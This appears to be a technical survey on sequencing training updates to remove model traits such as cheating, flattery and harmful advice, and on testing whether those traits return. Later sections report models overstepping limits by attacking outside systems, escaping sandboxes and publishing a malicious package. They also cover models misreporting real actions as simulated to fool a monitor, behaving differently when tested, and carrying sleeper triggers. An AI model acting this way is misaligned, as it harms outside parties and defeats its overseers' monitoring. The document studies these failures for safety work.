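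For the model that gave harmful advice after training on insecure code, SFT before GRPO seems to have been a mistake. GRPO alone reduced the rate of misaligned answers on GPT-OSS-20B from 29.5% to 0.25%, while GRPO after SFT reached only 3.15%. GRPO was unlikely to lack a training signal without SFT, because the model already answered most prompts acceptably and GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 0 to 100, so exact ties would be unusual. The size of the difference is uncertain, since 0.25% corresponds to two responses out of 800 and the runs with SFT varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.87 points. GRPO alone still had the lower rate after further training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, at 3.2% compared with 6.3% for GRPO after SFT.

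### Training from partway through a bad response

Once the trait is mostly removed, nearly every sample is good, so RL again has few differences between samples to learn from. The model also isn't trained to recover from a response that starts badly. He et al. build on earlier evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a response. If later training makes a bad opening likely again, the model may continue it through the rest of the response.

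Their method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), therefore starts some of the model's responses partway through a bad one. It has three stages:

1. **Collect bad responses.** The organism answers each training prompt 50 times, and a judge keeps the responses that show the trait. For harmful advice, this left about six per prompt on average and at least one for 96% of prompts.
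2. **Optionally, run a short SFT stage.** This is the same single pass that came before GRPO.
3. **Run RL from several starting points.** The current model responds to each prompt from the beginning and also continues from one or more forced openings, usually two. Each opening is a bad response cut off at a random point, within the first 256 tokens for cheating and the first 40 for harmful advice.

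In the cheating experiment, for example, a forced opening might end just after the model has noticed the hint and decided to follow it. The model must then abandon the hint and reach the true answer. The reward depends only on what the model writes after the forced opening, and training changes only the probability of that part.

Let x be the prompt, h the forced opening (empty for an ordinary response) and y the continuation. PEARL maximises

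E[ (π_θ(y|x,h) / π_old(y|x,h)) · A(y; x,h) ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

π_old is the version of the model that wrote the samples, and the ratio measures how much training has since changed the probability of y. A is the GRPO advantage, limited to between −2 and 2. The last term penalises movement away from a reference model, though β was zero in the cheating experiment. PEARL computes A separately for each combination of prompt and opening, so a continuation that recovers from a bad opening is compared with other continuations of that opening rather than with responses that had a clean start.

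PEARL gave the best accuracy of any method on both cheating models. Its flip rate on Qwen3-4B was 1.6%, compared with 1.3% for SFT followed by GRPO, but each run had only roughly 100 questions, so the two rates are effectively equal. On harmful advice, PEARL reached 0.13% without the SFT stage and 1.02% with it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions unrelated to the trait was 53.3%, compared with 55.2% for the original model.

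PEARL's three starting points per prompt also give it up to three times as many samples as GRPO, which could by itself explain the gain. But when GRPO was given the same 24 samples per prompt as PEARL, the GRPO model still gave misaligned answers to 1.5% of prompts after 18,000 further examples of insecure code, compared with 0.12% for the PEARL model. Another method, Prefix-SFT, used the same bad openings but trained the model to reproduce a set recovery, made up of a sentence renouncing the bad course and then a good reference answer. Its rate of misaligned answers started low, at 1.6%, but rose to 12.5% after the same further training. The durability therefore seems to come from combining bad openings with the model's own attempts to recover.

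PEARL may have taught the model to score well with GPT-4o-mini in particular, since GPT-4o-mini supplied both the reward and the main measurements. Three other judge models ranked SFT, GRPO and PEARL in the same order after the further training, which makes this less likely. The method also needs enough samples at each starting point. With four samples, adding a second forced opening made the removal less durable, but with eight it gave the most durable result.

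### How long the removals lasted

He and colleagues measured how much of each trait came back when they continued training the corrected models on the data that had caused it and, separately, on 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-20B. For harmful advice, both GRPO and PEARL include the SFT stage.

| Method | Cheating after removal | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples | Harmful advice after removal | After 18,000 insecure-code examples |
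|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

PEARL lasted best in every column, but it only slowed the return of cheating. Cheating also roughly doubled after training on the reasoning data, which contained no cheating. A developer who removes a trait and then trains for ability could therefore accidentally bring part of the trait back. Harmful advice did not return in this way, and the SFT model's rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9% after the reasoning data.

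The original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never learned to give harmful advice, reached 26.5% after the same 18,000 insecure-code examples. So even the least durable removal in the table left the model harder to corrupt than one with no corrective training.

On Qwen3-4B, plain SFT held up longer than PEARL. Both had a flip rate of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 examples SFT's rate was clearly lower. He et al. suggest that SFT benefits when its examples can target a specific cue. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of examples gave SFT no such advantage on GPT-OSS-20B.

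Training on ordinary reasoning examples removed most of the cheating that GRPO had failed to remove from the smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The GRPO checkpoint's flip rate fell from 74.8% to 5.2%, and its accuracy doubled to 50.8%. The flip rates for SFT and PEARL after the same training, 4.5% and 4.0%, are therefore weak evidence that those removals were durable, since the reasoning data brought even a heavily cheating model to about the same level. Training the untreated organism on the reasoning data would show whether the failed GRPO stage had contributed anything.

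### Suppress, add noise, then distil

PEARL starts from weights that produce the trait, and it may leave much of what produced it in place. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how much can survive even when a model's outputs look perfect. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The researchers used small models whose training they controlled. One had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the aim was to remove its Korean. Another was trained on arithmetic, and the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For each, they also trained an oracle, a model whose training data never included the unwanted material.

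They first trained the original model to copy the oracle, minimising

KL(P_T ‖ P_S) = Σ_v P_T(v|x) log( P_T(v|x) / P_S(v|x) ),

where v runs over the possible next tokens and P_T and P_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to them. The loss fell almost to zero on wanted and unwanted material alike. By its outputs, the student was now practically the same model as the oracle. Yet when the researchers trained both on the unwanted material for 500 steps, the student regained the ability much faster. A second student, which had copied the same outputs from random starting weights, relearned about as slowly as the oracle.

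The difference comes from the loss, whose gradient is close to zero once the outputs match. Training then barely changes weights that still encode Korean but no longer affect the output. A student that starts from random weights has no encoding of Korean, and the teacher's outputs give it little to build one from. This account fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that a model keeps its internal representations of a grammar rule long after it stops using the rule.

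A developer who wants to remove an ability has no model trained on filtered data to copy, so Lee and colleagues made a substitute by suppressing the ability in the original model. They then distilled this substitute into a student that started with random weights. One of their three suppression methods, MaxEnt, trains the model on unwanted material to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens, while continuing ordinary training on the wanted material. Distillation slowed relearning of the ability for all three methods, in some cases almost to the rate of a model trained on filtered data.

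The quality of the first step limits what the second can achieve. In arithmetic, MaxEnt left 80% accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. Another method, which disrupts the model's internal activations, left 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from the resulting model was less resistant to relearning. Distilling first would copy the unwanted ability into the student, and the later suppression would be as shallow as before.

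Training a student from nothing is expensive, so the full method, Unlearn-Noise-Distil-on-Outputs (UNDO), inserts a step that only partly destroys the suppressed model:

θ_noised = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN.

N is a set of random weights, β scales them, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the extent of the damage. The model is intact at α = 0, and nothing of it remains at α = 1. If α and β are both 1, the student starts from ordinary random weights. Distillation from the undamaged suppressed model then repairs the student. Greater damage erases more of the hidden ability but takes longer to repair, so a developer can adjust α to balance robustness against computing time.

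At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, used 60–80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The saving on labels is much more useful than the saving on computation, because 60% of the computation needed to pretrain a large commercial model would be a huge amount to use for removing one trait. The method makes more sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one and can suppress the trait in the large model first.

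Lee and colleagues also found that the method made the removal of hazardous knowledge more robust, but they didn't test it on behavioural traits. One foreseeable difficulty is that the loss trains the student to match all of the teacher's output probabilities, so a teacher that still flatters users in 3% of its responses will tend to produce a student that does the same.

### A repair stage between SFT and RL

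*Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of six Arabic-centred models, with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, whose developers added an extra stage to remove a fault that SFT had made worse. A reasoning model can start repeating a stretch of text and continue until it runs out of space, without reaching an answer. The developers measured this on 3,061 prompts at three low sampling temperatures, which reduce randomness and make loops more likely. Averaged over the six models, 8.2% of responses looped before SFT and 13.8% after it.

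The repair stage uses final token preference optimisation (FTPO), which changes the model's choice at the single point where a loop begins. The SFT model first writes responses to a large set of prompts, and a program searches them for loops. The first meaningful token of the first repetition becomes the rejected token r. The alternatives, a set C, are other tokens that the model itself considered plausible there. If z_c and z_r are the scores (logits) that the model gives to an alternative c and to r, the main part of the loss is

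(1/|C|) Σ_{c∈C} w_c log(1 + exp(ε − (z_c − z_r))).

This pushes each alternative above the rejected token. The weight w_c shrinks to zero as the gap reaches ε, which the developers set to 2, so training stops pushing alternatives that already lead by that much. A second part penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens. Each model trained on at most about 11,000 such cases, and training stopped early, once about 35% of the alternatives scored above the rejected token.

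The average rate of loops fell from 13.8% to 1.2%. The smallest model improved most, from 31.1% to 1.2%, while the largest went from 5.4% to 1.9%. After RL, the average rate fell further, to 0.6%.

This stage has to follow SFT because its data come from the SFT model's own loops, so a designer who changed the SFT stage would need to collect the data again. The reason for putting it before RL is less certain. In the mathematics and coding tasks, a response that loops until it reaches the length limit gets no reward, regardless of the reasoning before the loop, so fewer loops should give RL more useful comparisons. But the rewards for following instructions also penalise repetition directly, so RL might have removed many loops without this stage. *Jais 3* reports no run that skips the stage or moves it to the end, so it shows that the sequence works at production scale but not that its order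 is best.

### Correcting bad examples or deleting them

Designing a sequence means choosing suitable data for each stage as well as the order of the stages. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared deleting harmful examples from a fine-tuning set, which is the natural response to finding them, with keeping the same questions and correcting the answers.

Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of harmless conversations. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of a set of open questions, most of them unrelated to medicine. Epifano then picked a random portion of the bad examples and trained fresh copies of the original model, either leaving those examples out or replacing their answers with corrected ones written by another model. All versions trained for 857 steps, and each result is the average of three runs.

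| Share of bad examples treated | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be chance, but those at 25% and 50% were statistically significant. When Epifano treated a quarter of the examples, the model's medical answers also scored 12.9 points higher after correction than after deletion.

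The corrected answers must teach the model something that counteracts the remaining bad ones. Correcting a bad example does lower the proportion of bad examples more than deleting it, because the training set stays the same size, but this can't explain the gap. Deleting half of the bad examples leaves them as 33% of the training set, and correcting a quarter leaves them as 37.5%, yet the model trained on the corrected set gave far fewer misaligned answers.

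Several controls help identify what that is. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers while keeping their bad advice left the rate at 29.6%, so new wording alone did not seem to help. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding correct answers to *other* medical questions gave 23.1%, about halfway between deletion and correction. When the added examples covered unrelated subjects such as bicycles and pets, answers rewritten by a language model gave 21.8%, but the original human answers gave 26.3%, hardly better than deletion. Telling the rewriting model to be especially careful and to avoid harm made no measurable difference. It is unclear why the rewritten answers worked better than the human ones, since the questions were the same.

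Correction also beat deletion on a second base model and on bad financial advice. In a further test, Epifano trained a model on examples of exploiting flaws in how tasks were scored. Deleting a quarter of those examples left the model's average score for this behaviour unchanged at about 63 out of 100, while replacing them with honest solutions lowered it by 21 points. This was just short of the 21.3 points Epifano had set in advance as the threshold for a clear success.

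All of these comparisons require repeating the stage that caused the trait. In a second experiment, Epifano instead tried to correct the model that had already learned from the bad advice, training it for 107 more steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. Ordinary conversations reduced misaligned answers from 28.5% to 14.9%. Corrected answers to the original medical questions reduced them to 2.4%, and correct answers to other medical questions to 2.5%. This kind of repair seems to need good examples from the right subject, but not the original questions. Epifano did not test whether the repair lasts through further training. The model organisms were also simple, in most cases a minimal adapter on a single layer, so a trait that full training has spread through the network may be harder to correct.

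### When each ordering is justified

Before training anything, a designer can check whether RL needs SFT first by sampling several responses to each training prompt, scoring them, and counting the prompts whose scores differ. If many prompts have mixed scores, RL can start without SFT. *Jais 3* did this check for its largest model, drawing eight samples for each new instruction-following prompt and discarding the prompts that the model always or never solved.

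RL can work even when the model rarely succeeds at first. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied RL to a 1-billion-parameter model at different points in its pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt. RL raised this to about 18%, although some runs on such early checkpoints never improved. After 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as SFT followed by RL. On harder competition problems, RL alone trailed SFT until the pretraining data included more mathematics. The model's success rate over several attempts before RL was a good predictor of how well RL would work.

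Starting with SFT also has drawbacks. When Bansal and colleagues ran SFT and then RL, the RL stage raised the model's success rate on the first attempt but lowered its chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts. RL alone raised both. SFT seems to narrow the range of responses available to RL, which may also be why it made GRPO worse on harmful advice. SFT also lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, whereas RL left them almost unchanged. These results come from a small model on mathematics problems, but they are a good reason to keep an SFT stage short and to leave it out when the samples already vary.

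The extra sampling that PEARL needs is easiest to justify when a trait has no identifiable trigger and other people will go on training the model. For a trait with a known trigger, SFT on targeted examples takes less compute, and its effect may last as long. Suppressing the trait before distilling is worthwhile if a developer already plans to distil, provided that the suppression hasn't badly damaged the teacher. A separate repair stage before RL makes sense if the fault prevents the model from reaching an answer that RL can score. If the RL reward already penalises the fault, the designer should first try RL without the repair.

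It may also be possible to avoid choosing an order. Bansal and colleagues computed an SFT update and an RL update from the same weights at every step and applied their average. Among the methods that used one worked solution per problem, including SFT followed by RL, this gave the best chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts. Anyone who proposes SFT followed by RL to remove a trait should compare it with this combined update, using the same data and amount of computation.

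## How to test whether a trait has gone

An update can lower the trait it targets while raising another, and a trait removed by one update can come back after a later one. A designer who measures only the latest target will miss both. Measuring every trait after every update is safer, as is training copies of the finished model a little further to see whether removed traits return. The evidence below on triggers and test recognition concerns behaviours, but much of the evidence on retraining comes from experiments on facts rather than behaviours.

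### One row per step and one column per trait

The designer keeps a table with a row for the starting checkpoint, a row for the checkpoint after each update, and a column for each trait and ability. The designer must test every checkpoint with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge, because otherwise a change in the measurement could be mistaken for a change in the model.

Let r_k be a trait's rate after update k and a_k the score on an ability test, where k = 0 is the start and k = K the end. Four quantities can be read from the table:

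immediate removal by update k = r_{k−1} − r_k, for the trait it targets

off-target change from update k = r_k − r_{k−1}, for every other trait

ability lost = a_0 − a_K

return = r_K − min(r_m, …, r_K), where m is the update that removed the trait

Return is the final rate minus the lowest rate since removal. The example below uses invented figures for three steps and three traits.

| Checkpoint | Flattery | Cheating | Harmful advice | Ability score |
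|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 12% | 70% |
| After step 1, against flattery | 6% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| After step 2, against cheating | 8% | 5% | 12% | 68% |
| After step 3, against harmful advice | 27% | 6% | 2% | 68% |

Step 3 succeeds on the trait it targets, cutting harmful advice by 10 points without reducing ability. But it also raises flattery by 19 points, and flattery's return is 27 − 6 = 21 points. A designer who compared only the first and last rows would miss this, because all three traits end lower than they started. With the full table, the designer can go back to the checkpoint after step 2 and redesign only step 3.

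The table shows where in the sequence flattery returned, but not why. Removing harmful advice may have restored it, or any further training might have. To find out, the designer can train the step 2 checkpoint on neutral data for the same length and see whether flattery rises again. The measured rise also tends to be slightly too large, because it starts from the lowest of several noisy measurements, which usually lies below the true rate. Measuring the lowest-scoring checkpoint again with fresh responses corrects this.

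The off-target columns can reveal problems that reading through the training data would miss. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that were all acceptable in their own context, then tested the models where the same behaviour was inappropriate. The rate of misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The test prompts should therefore include situations where the newly trained behaviour would be wrong. For example, after an update that teaches candour, a designer might test how the model replies to someone recently bereaved.

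### The retraining test

The trait may return easily even if the rate in the last row is low. To test this, the designer fine-tunes a copy of the final checkpoint on examples that show the trait, and measures the rate on the usual prompts after, say, 100, 500 and 2,000 examples. The designer also trains a second copy on unrelated data, to imitate the ordinary training a model may receive later. Plotting the rate against the number of examples gives a curve for each kind of data. He and colleagues used both kinds of data when they compared PEARL with other methods.

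Measuring misalignment throughout retraining is more useful than measuring it only at the end. When the SFT-corrected model was retrained on 18,000 examples of insecure code, nearly a third of the rise in misaligned answers came in the first 2,000. That early rise matters most to a developer who expects others to do only light fine-tuning.

Training on enough examples of a trait will teach it to almost any model, so a rising curve during further training doesn't prove that the removal was shallow. The untreated model, which still has the trait, needs the same training as a control. The gap between its curve and the treated model's curve measures how much of the removal lasts. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this control in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, when they tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. A model with no unlearning scored 43.5% on a multiple-choice test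 after the same relearning, and they compared each method with that score. In their early trials, almost every method had seemed to work until relearning, which typically undid it at once.

The control is just as necessary with unrelated data, because such data may weaken a trait by itself. The reasoning examples seem to have done this with the smaller cheating model.

If a model that never had the trait is available, it should go through the same training. A treated model that picks up the trait faster than this clean model probably retains some of what produced it. *UNO* (2025) made this comparison for image generators, using a model retrained without the unwanted class of images. After relearning, every treated model produced less of the unwanted class than the retrained model on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. Each result came from a single run, but the difference suggests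 that a method's durability on one trait may not carry over to another.

Differences in how often the models show the trait at the start of the test can also distort the comparison. Suppose method A goes from 2% to 10% and method B from 8% to 14%. A rises more but still ends lower. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by saving checkpoints throughout the removal and comparing those from each method that had nearly the same starting rate and similar damage to ordinary text prediction.

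The other problem is that a badly damaged model can seem resistant to retraining. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B from which different methods had removed hazardous knowledge. The models from two methods that targeted the knowledge fairly precisely regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, because they could no longer do much of anything. Testers should therefore keep filling in the ability columns throughout the retraining test.

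The result also depends on which "unrelated" data is used for retraining. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few examples from the removed subject, or from closely related material, fully restored the knowledge, while general encyclopaedia text did not. Retraining on biology also restored removed knowledge of computer security, and vice versa, so the test should measure every removed trait, not just the one in the retraining data. *BLUR* (2025) also found that material closer to the removed text restored more of it.

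But closeness may depend on format as much as subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that questions in the same format about different people brought removed facts back, whereas text in another format about the same people did not. A shared format may also explain why the reasoning examples brought back some of the larger model's cheating, since both datasets consisted of worked solutions. This guess would be easy to test with one unrelated dataset that shares the format of the trait data and one that doesn't.

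### How many responses are enough

Suppose the trait appears in none of n independent responses. The largest true rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the U that solves

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 100 responses shows the trait, the upper bound U is 2.95%, so the true rate could still be near 3%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 responses with no cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which applies the same formula to errors in reading documents, gives about 2,995 responses for a bound of 0.1%.

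Comparing two checkpoints takes more responses than checking one. To distinguish rates p₁ and p₂ with a two-sided 5% test that detects the difference 80% of the time (80% power), each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent responses. For 2% against 4% this is about 1,140. In the invented table, 59 responses per checkpoint would be enough to detect flattery's rise from 8% to 27%, but confirming cheating's rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,200. Large returns are cheap to detect, and most of the cost comes from showing that a small change is real.

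A large table also produces false alarms. Three traits and three steps give nine changes to test, and if nothing had changed, nine independent tests at the 5% level would have a 37% chance of raising at least one alarm. The simplest correction is to test each change at a stricter threshold, 5% divided by nine. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, automatically applies corrections that miss fewer real changes. It covers all the comparisons, so a user can't correct only the ones that look interesting.

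These sample sizes assume independent responses, and repeated samples of one prompt usually aren't. If a model flatters a user about one business plan, it will probably do so again when asked the same thing. With m responses per prompt and a correlation ρ between responses to the same prompt, the sample is worth fewer independent responses by a factor of

1 + ρ(m − 1),

which *GYROval* (2026) recommends taking into account when evaluating language models. Eight prompts with 100 responses each give 800 responses. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth only about 73 independent ones, and the upper bound after zero cases rises from 0.4% to 4%. Sampling the same eight prompts forever would never be worth more than 80. It is much better to write more prompts: with ten responses each and the same correlation, about 217 prompts match 1,140 independent responses.

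This penalty applies when the designer wants to know how the model behaves on prompts like those in the test. If the designer cares only about the eight prompts themselves, which is rare, the 800 responses are separate draws and the smaller error is correct. The usual solution is to compute the error from differences between prompts, or to use the clustered standard errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which adjust for how similar the responses within each group (here, each prompt) are. Clustered errors become unreliable below about 50 groups. He and colleagues tested close to that number, with 48 prompts in addition to the eight standard ones for misaligned answers.

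Results also vary between training runs, and sampling more responses from one model doesn't measure that variation. When He and colleagues repeated GRPO on the smaller cheating model with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the flip rate was 9.5 points. A designer should run an update more than once before attributing a modest return of the trait to it.

### Falls in the rate that are not removals

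RL can make a trait seem to disappear if the same judge provides the reward and measures the result, because training favours whatever that judge scores highly, even by mistake. He and colleagues regraded responses with other judges and also ran training with one judge for the reward and another for the evaluation. A designer can go further by keeping one judge and a sample of human ratings entirely out of the design process.

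A model's own account of its actions can still mislead an independent judge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's models, attacked real systems while stating in its written reasoning that they were simulated. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read this reasoning, and about half when the company removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results. Grading responses both with and without the reasoning would expose this kind of error.

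A model can also appear to improve by refusing every request, which prevents harmful advice, or by writing nonsense, which prevents flattery. The table therefore needs separate columns for refusals and unusable responses, and the prompts should include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Some judges may also prefer longer answers, a confound that matters in the realignment experiments discussed later.

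Ability tests can miss the damage an update causes if they use different prompts from the trait test. After gradient ascent, the smaller cheating model got almost every question with a hint wrong, but its accuracy on questions without a hint was still 39.5%. A designer who saw only that score and the very low flip rate might find the loss of accuracy acceptable. Measuring accuracy on the trait test's own prompts makes this failure obvious.

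### Traits that survive under a trigger

A model can stop showing a trait on ordinary prompts but still show it on particular ones. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared, and the behaviour persisted through safety training. Triggers can also arise without anyone planting them. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three common remedies for the broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrow bad data. All three worked on standard questions but left some misbehaviour on prompts that resembled the bad data.

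The first remedy was to dilute the bad data. When 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes for other food, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. However, it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry. With a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but rose to 22.3% when the system prompt required answers in a Python string, even though the questions were unrelated to programming.

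The researchers also trained in two stages, first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations. After the full second stage, GPT-4o's rate was about 0.1% on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python instruction. That 0.41% is roughly ten responses out of 2,400, concentrated in two of the eight questions, so the evidence for a surviving trigger is much weaker than for the mixtures. The experiments weren't designed to compare mixing with a sequence, but the gap between 22.3% and 0.41% suggests that a separate corrective stage can leave less of the trait.

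The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad training examples so that the behaviour seems expected and the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues applied it to data that taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave that name in 31% of responses. Inoculated models rarely gave it without a system prompt, but almost always did when given the training instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour at a substantial rate. Results varied greatly between training runs. With one similar prompt, some models never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time.

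Given these results, each trait needs extra columns. One can cover the standard questions in the format of the bad training data, another the same questions moved into its subject area, and others the questions asked with the system prompts from training or with reworded and reversed versions of those prompts. A model without the bad training should answer the same prompts, in case the wording itself causes misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues made this comparison for models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. When questions were framed as class material, GPT-4.1 trained on this code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while a version trained on secure code almost never did.

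Averaging over questions can also hide triggers. As the share of insecure code in the mixture grew, the overall rate under the Python instruction rose steadily, but for some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The designer should keep the results for each question as well as the overall rate. Trigger prompts are easiest to build when the designer knows which data caused the trait. For a trait that arose in pretraining, the designer may have no list of cues to work from.

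### What Anthropic's audits missed

Even a developer that tests extensively can fail to test the conditions that matter. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All occurred in cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

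Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It had seen milder forms of both traits before, but its audits before release did not show that they could be this severe. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within the permitted scope.

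It has since added three scenarios to its standard tests before release. In the first, a model must find a hidden piece of information, but the only solution lies outside the systems it is permitted to use. The second contains software tasks that can be completed only by probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. The third recreates part of an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The table gives the share of runs with a severely harmful action, an attempted escape and an attack, respectively.

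| Scenario | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solution within scope | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Sandbox escape | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row would be hard to interpret without a model known to have the trait. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how tasks were scored, and this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The scenario can therefore detect the behaviour, at least in a model with a strong tendency towards it. A model organism can serve the same purpose in any removal project. If a test doesn't find the trait before the removal, failing to find it afterwards isn't evidence that the removal worked.

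The same report gives a real example of why small changes between checkpoints deserve attention. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one on early versions of tasks designed to teach the model appropriate limits, such as an impossible task that rewarded only accepting failure. It trained the other without those tasks and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake.

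A later experiment started from a checkpoint partway through the same RL training and used a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the version with the broader training 2.8. Anthropic hadn't been tracking this trait closely during training before the incidents, so it originally chose between versions without the most important measurement.

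### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, studied training against scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't intend. The trained models took fewer covert actions, but their reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced them. Some of the apparent reduction could therefore disappear in real use.

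Tests can also overstate a trait. In every run of Anthropic's scenario with no permitted solution where a model took a severely harmful action, the model wrote in its reasoning that it believed something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 believed the whole environment was fake in 76% of its severely harmful runs, and only the people or organisations in the other 24%. The scenario was in fact a simulation, so the 82% rate may overstate what Mythos 5 would do if it had no reason for doubt. The automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. Comparisons between models are safer than the absolute rates, although a model that spots simulations more often would still look worse.

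Changing the evidence a model sees is more informative than asking what it believes. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation was therefore a poor predictor of what would change its behaviour.

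A designer can use the same method to check a removal. Each test prompt needs one version with signs of a test and another with signs of real use, and the original and corrected models should each answer both. If the correction lowers the trait's rate only in the first version, it has probably taught the model to behave well in tests. The method depends on making the second version convincing, which is difficult. Anthropic used a language model to write messages in its scenarios, and suspects that they sometimes read that way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

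## Search methods for choosing and ordering updates

A designer with several candidate updates must choose which to use and in what order. With few candidates, trying every sequence may be feasible. Otherwise the designer needs a search method that finds a good sequence while training only some of the possible sequences. The published systems below all search for higher scores on tasks such as mathematics or chemistry. None searches for a way to remove a trait, so the examples about traits use invented figures.

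### Counting the sequences

Suppose there are five candidate updates, and a sequence may use up to three of them, each at most once. There are 5 sequences of one update, 5 × 4 = 20 of two, and 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 of three, for a total of 85.

Training each sequence separately from the starting checkpoint would take 5 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 60 × 3 = 225 training runs. But many sequences begin with the same steps. If the designer saves the checkpoint after every run, each sequence needs only one new run, because its earlier steps have already been trained as a shorter sequence, and the total falls to 85. This also works for RL, whose training data depend on the current model, because the shared steps are the same. It requires each update to start with an empty optimiser and its own learning-rate schedule.

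Sharing runs between sequences requires storing checkpoints. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so 85 full checkpoints need about 1.2 terabytes, though adapters need far less. Sharing also makes the sequences' scores less independent. Each of the five updates comes first in 17 sequences, and all 17 build on a single run of that update, so an unusually good or bad run shifts all their scores together.

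The number of possible sequences grows quickly. If each update can use one of three learning rates, the 85 sequences become 1,815. With ten updates to choose from and sequences up to five updates long, there are 36,100 even with fixed settings.

### Greedy choice and beam search

Greedy search trains each of the five updates separately from the starting checkpoint and keeps the one that leaves the lowest trait rate. It then tries the remaining four from there, and finally the remaining three. This takes 12 runs instead of 85, but it can miss a good sequence whose first step does not lower the trait rate.

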